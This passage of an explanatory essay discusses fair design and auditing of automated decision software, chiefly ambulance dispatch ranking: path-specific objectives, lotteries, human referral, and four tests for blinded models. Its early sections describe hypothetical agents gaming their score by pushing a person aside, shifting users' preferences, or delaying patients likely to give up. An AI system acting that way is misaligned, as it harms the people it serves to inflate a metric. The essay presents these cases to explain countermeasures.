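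In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

A causal diagram of this problem has two routes from the agent's decision to its score:

- Decision → the path the agent takes → score
- Decision → the person's position → score

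An agent that maximizes its score in the usual way pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along approved routes. Here the designers delete the arrow from the decision to the person's position before calculating the score. Write a for an action, ā for a default action such as waiting, and Z for the person's position:

Ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z_a)]

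Path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The ordinary objective uses the person's position as it would be after the agent's action. The path-specific objective uses their position as it would be under the default, in which they are still on the path. The agent therefore gains nothing by pushing them, and it takes the long way. It can still see the person, so if they fall into the river by accident, it takes the short path. The objective gives it no reason to help them out of the river.

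Designers have to estimate what would have happened under the default. They can simulate a policy they trust, write a rule for how the fact normally changes, or hold the fact at its current value. When effects unfold over several steps, designers cannot establish the right answer from experiments alone and also need assumptions about how the world works.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in any topic it showed them. Each method reduced the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still changed. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, since a system can change preferences without having any incentive to.

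This method cannot replace blinding for race or age. Sending an ambulance doesn't change a patient's race, so the diagram has no arrow to delete, and the software could still favour one group. The method suits facts that the software can influence better. Suppose a service scores its dispatch software on average waiting time but leaves out patients who give up and take a taxi. The software could improve its score by delaying the patients most likely to give up. A path-specific objective would score each decision as if patients gave up only when they would have under the default, so discouraging them would not improve the score.

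### Deciding openly how much a fact should count

If people disagree about the tradeoff itself, a public body can settle it and publish the answer. A city council could give dispatch software patients' ages and rule that everyone's survival counts equally, so the software may use age to predict whether a patient will survive but not to decide how much that survival matters. In conventional software, an engineer can write this rule into the objective and a critic can check the code, but a language model might only be given the rule as an instruction, which it may not follow.

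A lottery is useful when two patients have almost equal claims. If their expected gains in survival differ by d, a coin toss saves d/2 fewer lives on average than choosing the patient who would gain more. A service that tossed a coin only when the difference was below 0.02 would lose less than 0.01 lives per toss on average. But if one patient would gain 0.60 and the other 0.10, the average loss would be 0.25 lives. Race cannot influence a fair draw, though it can still influence the estimates used to decide which patients enter it.

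The software could also refer difficult cases to a dispatcher, who can consider facts the software lacks and answer for the choice. But she needs time and has biases of her own. She may also just accept the software's ranking. The Swedish dispatchers chose the top-ranked patient much more often when they could see which patient the software had ranked first. The service could ask her to record her own choice before she sees the ranking, much as Californian prosecutors record a decision before they see the full file.

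### Comparing the alternatives

| Design | Leakage | Accuracy | Accountability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blinding | Proxies can bring the fact back unnoticed | Falls if the fact is useful | Weak, because nobody can measure gaps between groups | Best if nobody collects the fact |
| Blinded decider with an auditor | The same, but the auditor can measure it | The same until an audit leads to improvements | Strong if the auditor publishes results | Someone must hold or estimate the fact |
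| Separate redaction | Lower in free text, though some clues remain | May fall further if redaction removes useful context | Good if the service keeps both versions | The redacting program reads the full file |
| Path-specific objective | Not applicable, because the system sees the fact | Keeps the fact but gives up gains from changing it | Depends on whether designers publish the default | The system needs the fact |
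| Open weights | Not applicable | Can use all the evidence | Strong, because critics can challenge the weights | The system needs the fact |
| Lottery | None in the draw, but possible in who enters it | Small loss for near ties, large loss otherwise | The odds can be public | The draw needs no sensitive facts |
| Referral to a person | The person may see the fact directly | Depends on the person's judgement and time | A named person can answer for the choice | Another person sees the file |

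Adding an auditor is usually the best improvement on plain blinding, because the auditor can detect gaps between groups without giving the decision-maker more information. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A service that has promised callers never to record their immigration status cannot audit its decisions by status, but it could run a voluntary survey through another organization. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Meta has done something similar by having the polling company YouGov ask users about their race outside Meta's platform.

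Open weights are better than blinding when people accept a fact as evidence but reject it as a measure of someone's worth. Blinding is better when they reject any use of the fact, or when nobody can verify how the system uses it.

### Four tests for a blinded system

An auditor can test a blinded system in four steps:

1. Try to predict the withheld fact from the remaining inputs.
2. Run counterfactual swaps on its proxies.
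3. Compare error rates between groups.
4. Calculate the implicit weights.

Suppose the Swedish ambulance service has removed age from its patient-ranking model, and an auditor wants to know how the model ranks patients over 75. The service stores patients' ages separately. The figures below are invented.

She first trains another model to identify patients over 75 from the remaining inputs, and it reaches an AUC of 0.90. With only the patients' symptoms, it reaches 0.65. The ranking model needs the symptoms, just as the charging cases needed the alleged offence, so 0.65 is the baseline. The increase to 0.90 comes from other inputs, such as the call type "general elderly" or a note that mentions a care home. The service can remove these and repeat the test. A result near 0.65 would mean that this predictor found little else that reveals age, though a better one might. A high result would mean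 that the ranking model could infer age, but not that it does.

To find out whether age affects the ranking, the auditor changes "general elderly" to a call type that matches the patient's symptoms. If the score stays the same, that label alone isn't affecting it, but several proxies together might be, so she should also change them as a set. Suppose the swap lowers the predicted risk by 6 percentage points. If past records show that the label is associated with 6 points of extra risk, the model is accurate, but age is influencing the ranking through a proxy. That defeats the purpose if the service wanted to exclude age altogether. If the records support only 2 points, the other 4 are an error that the service should correct whether or not it wanted to exclude age.

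Next, the auditor looks at patients who turned out to be seriously ill. The blinded model ranked 20% of those over 75 too low, compared with 10% of younger patients. She runs the same cases through the version that includes age. If its error rates are 12% and 10%, withholding age caused most of the gap, and the service has to decide whether its reason for withholding age justifies the extra mistakes. If they are still 20% and 10%, something else caused the gap, perhaps poorer notes about older patients. She also needs enough cases, since with 50 seriously ill patients in each group, the difference between 20% and 10% is only five people.

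Equal error rates would not prove the model was fair. If crews and hospitals treated older patients less often than they should, the recorded outcomes would understate those patients' needs, as costs did in the American hospital software.

For the last test, the auditor estimates how much each patient's chance of survival would improve if the ambulance came sooner. The model's risk score doesn't measure this, because some patients are at high risk however quickly the ambulance arrives. If the model regularly ranks younger patients who would gain 0.10 above older patients who would gain 0.13, it is acting as if a younger patient's survival counted more than 1.3 times as much as an older patient's. If she finds no such pattern in either direction, the ranking is consistent with giving everyone's survival equal weight.

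A system can pass the first two tests and fail the fourth. In that case, the inputs reveal little about age and swapping the proxies hardly changes the ranking, but older patients still lose out. Removing more inputs would probably not help. The service would need to reconsider what the model predicts, or the 4:2:1:1 weights that combine its predictions into a score.
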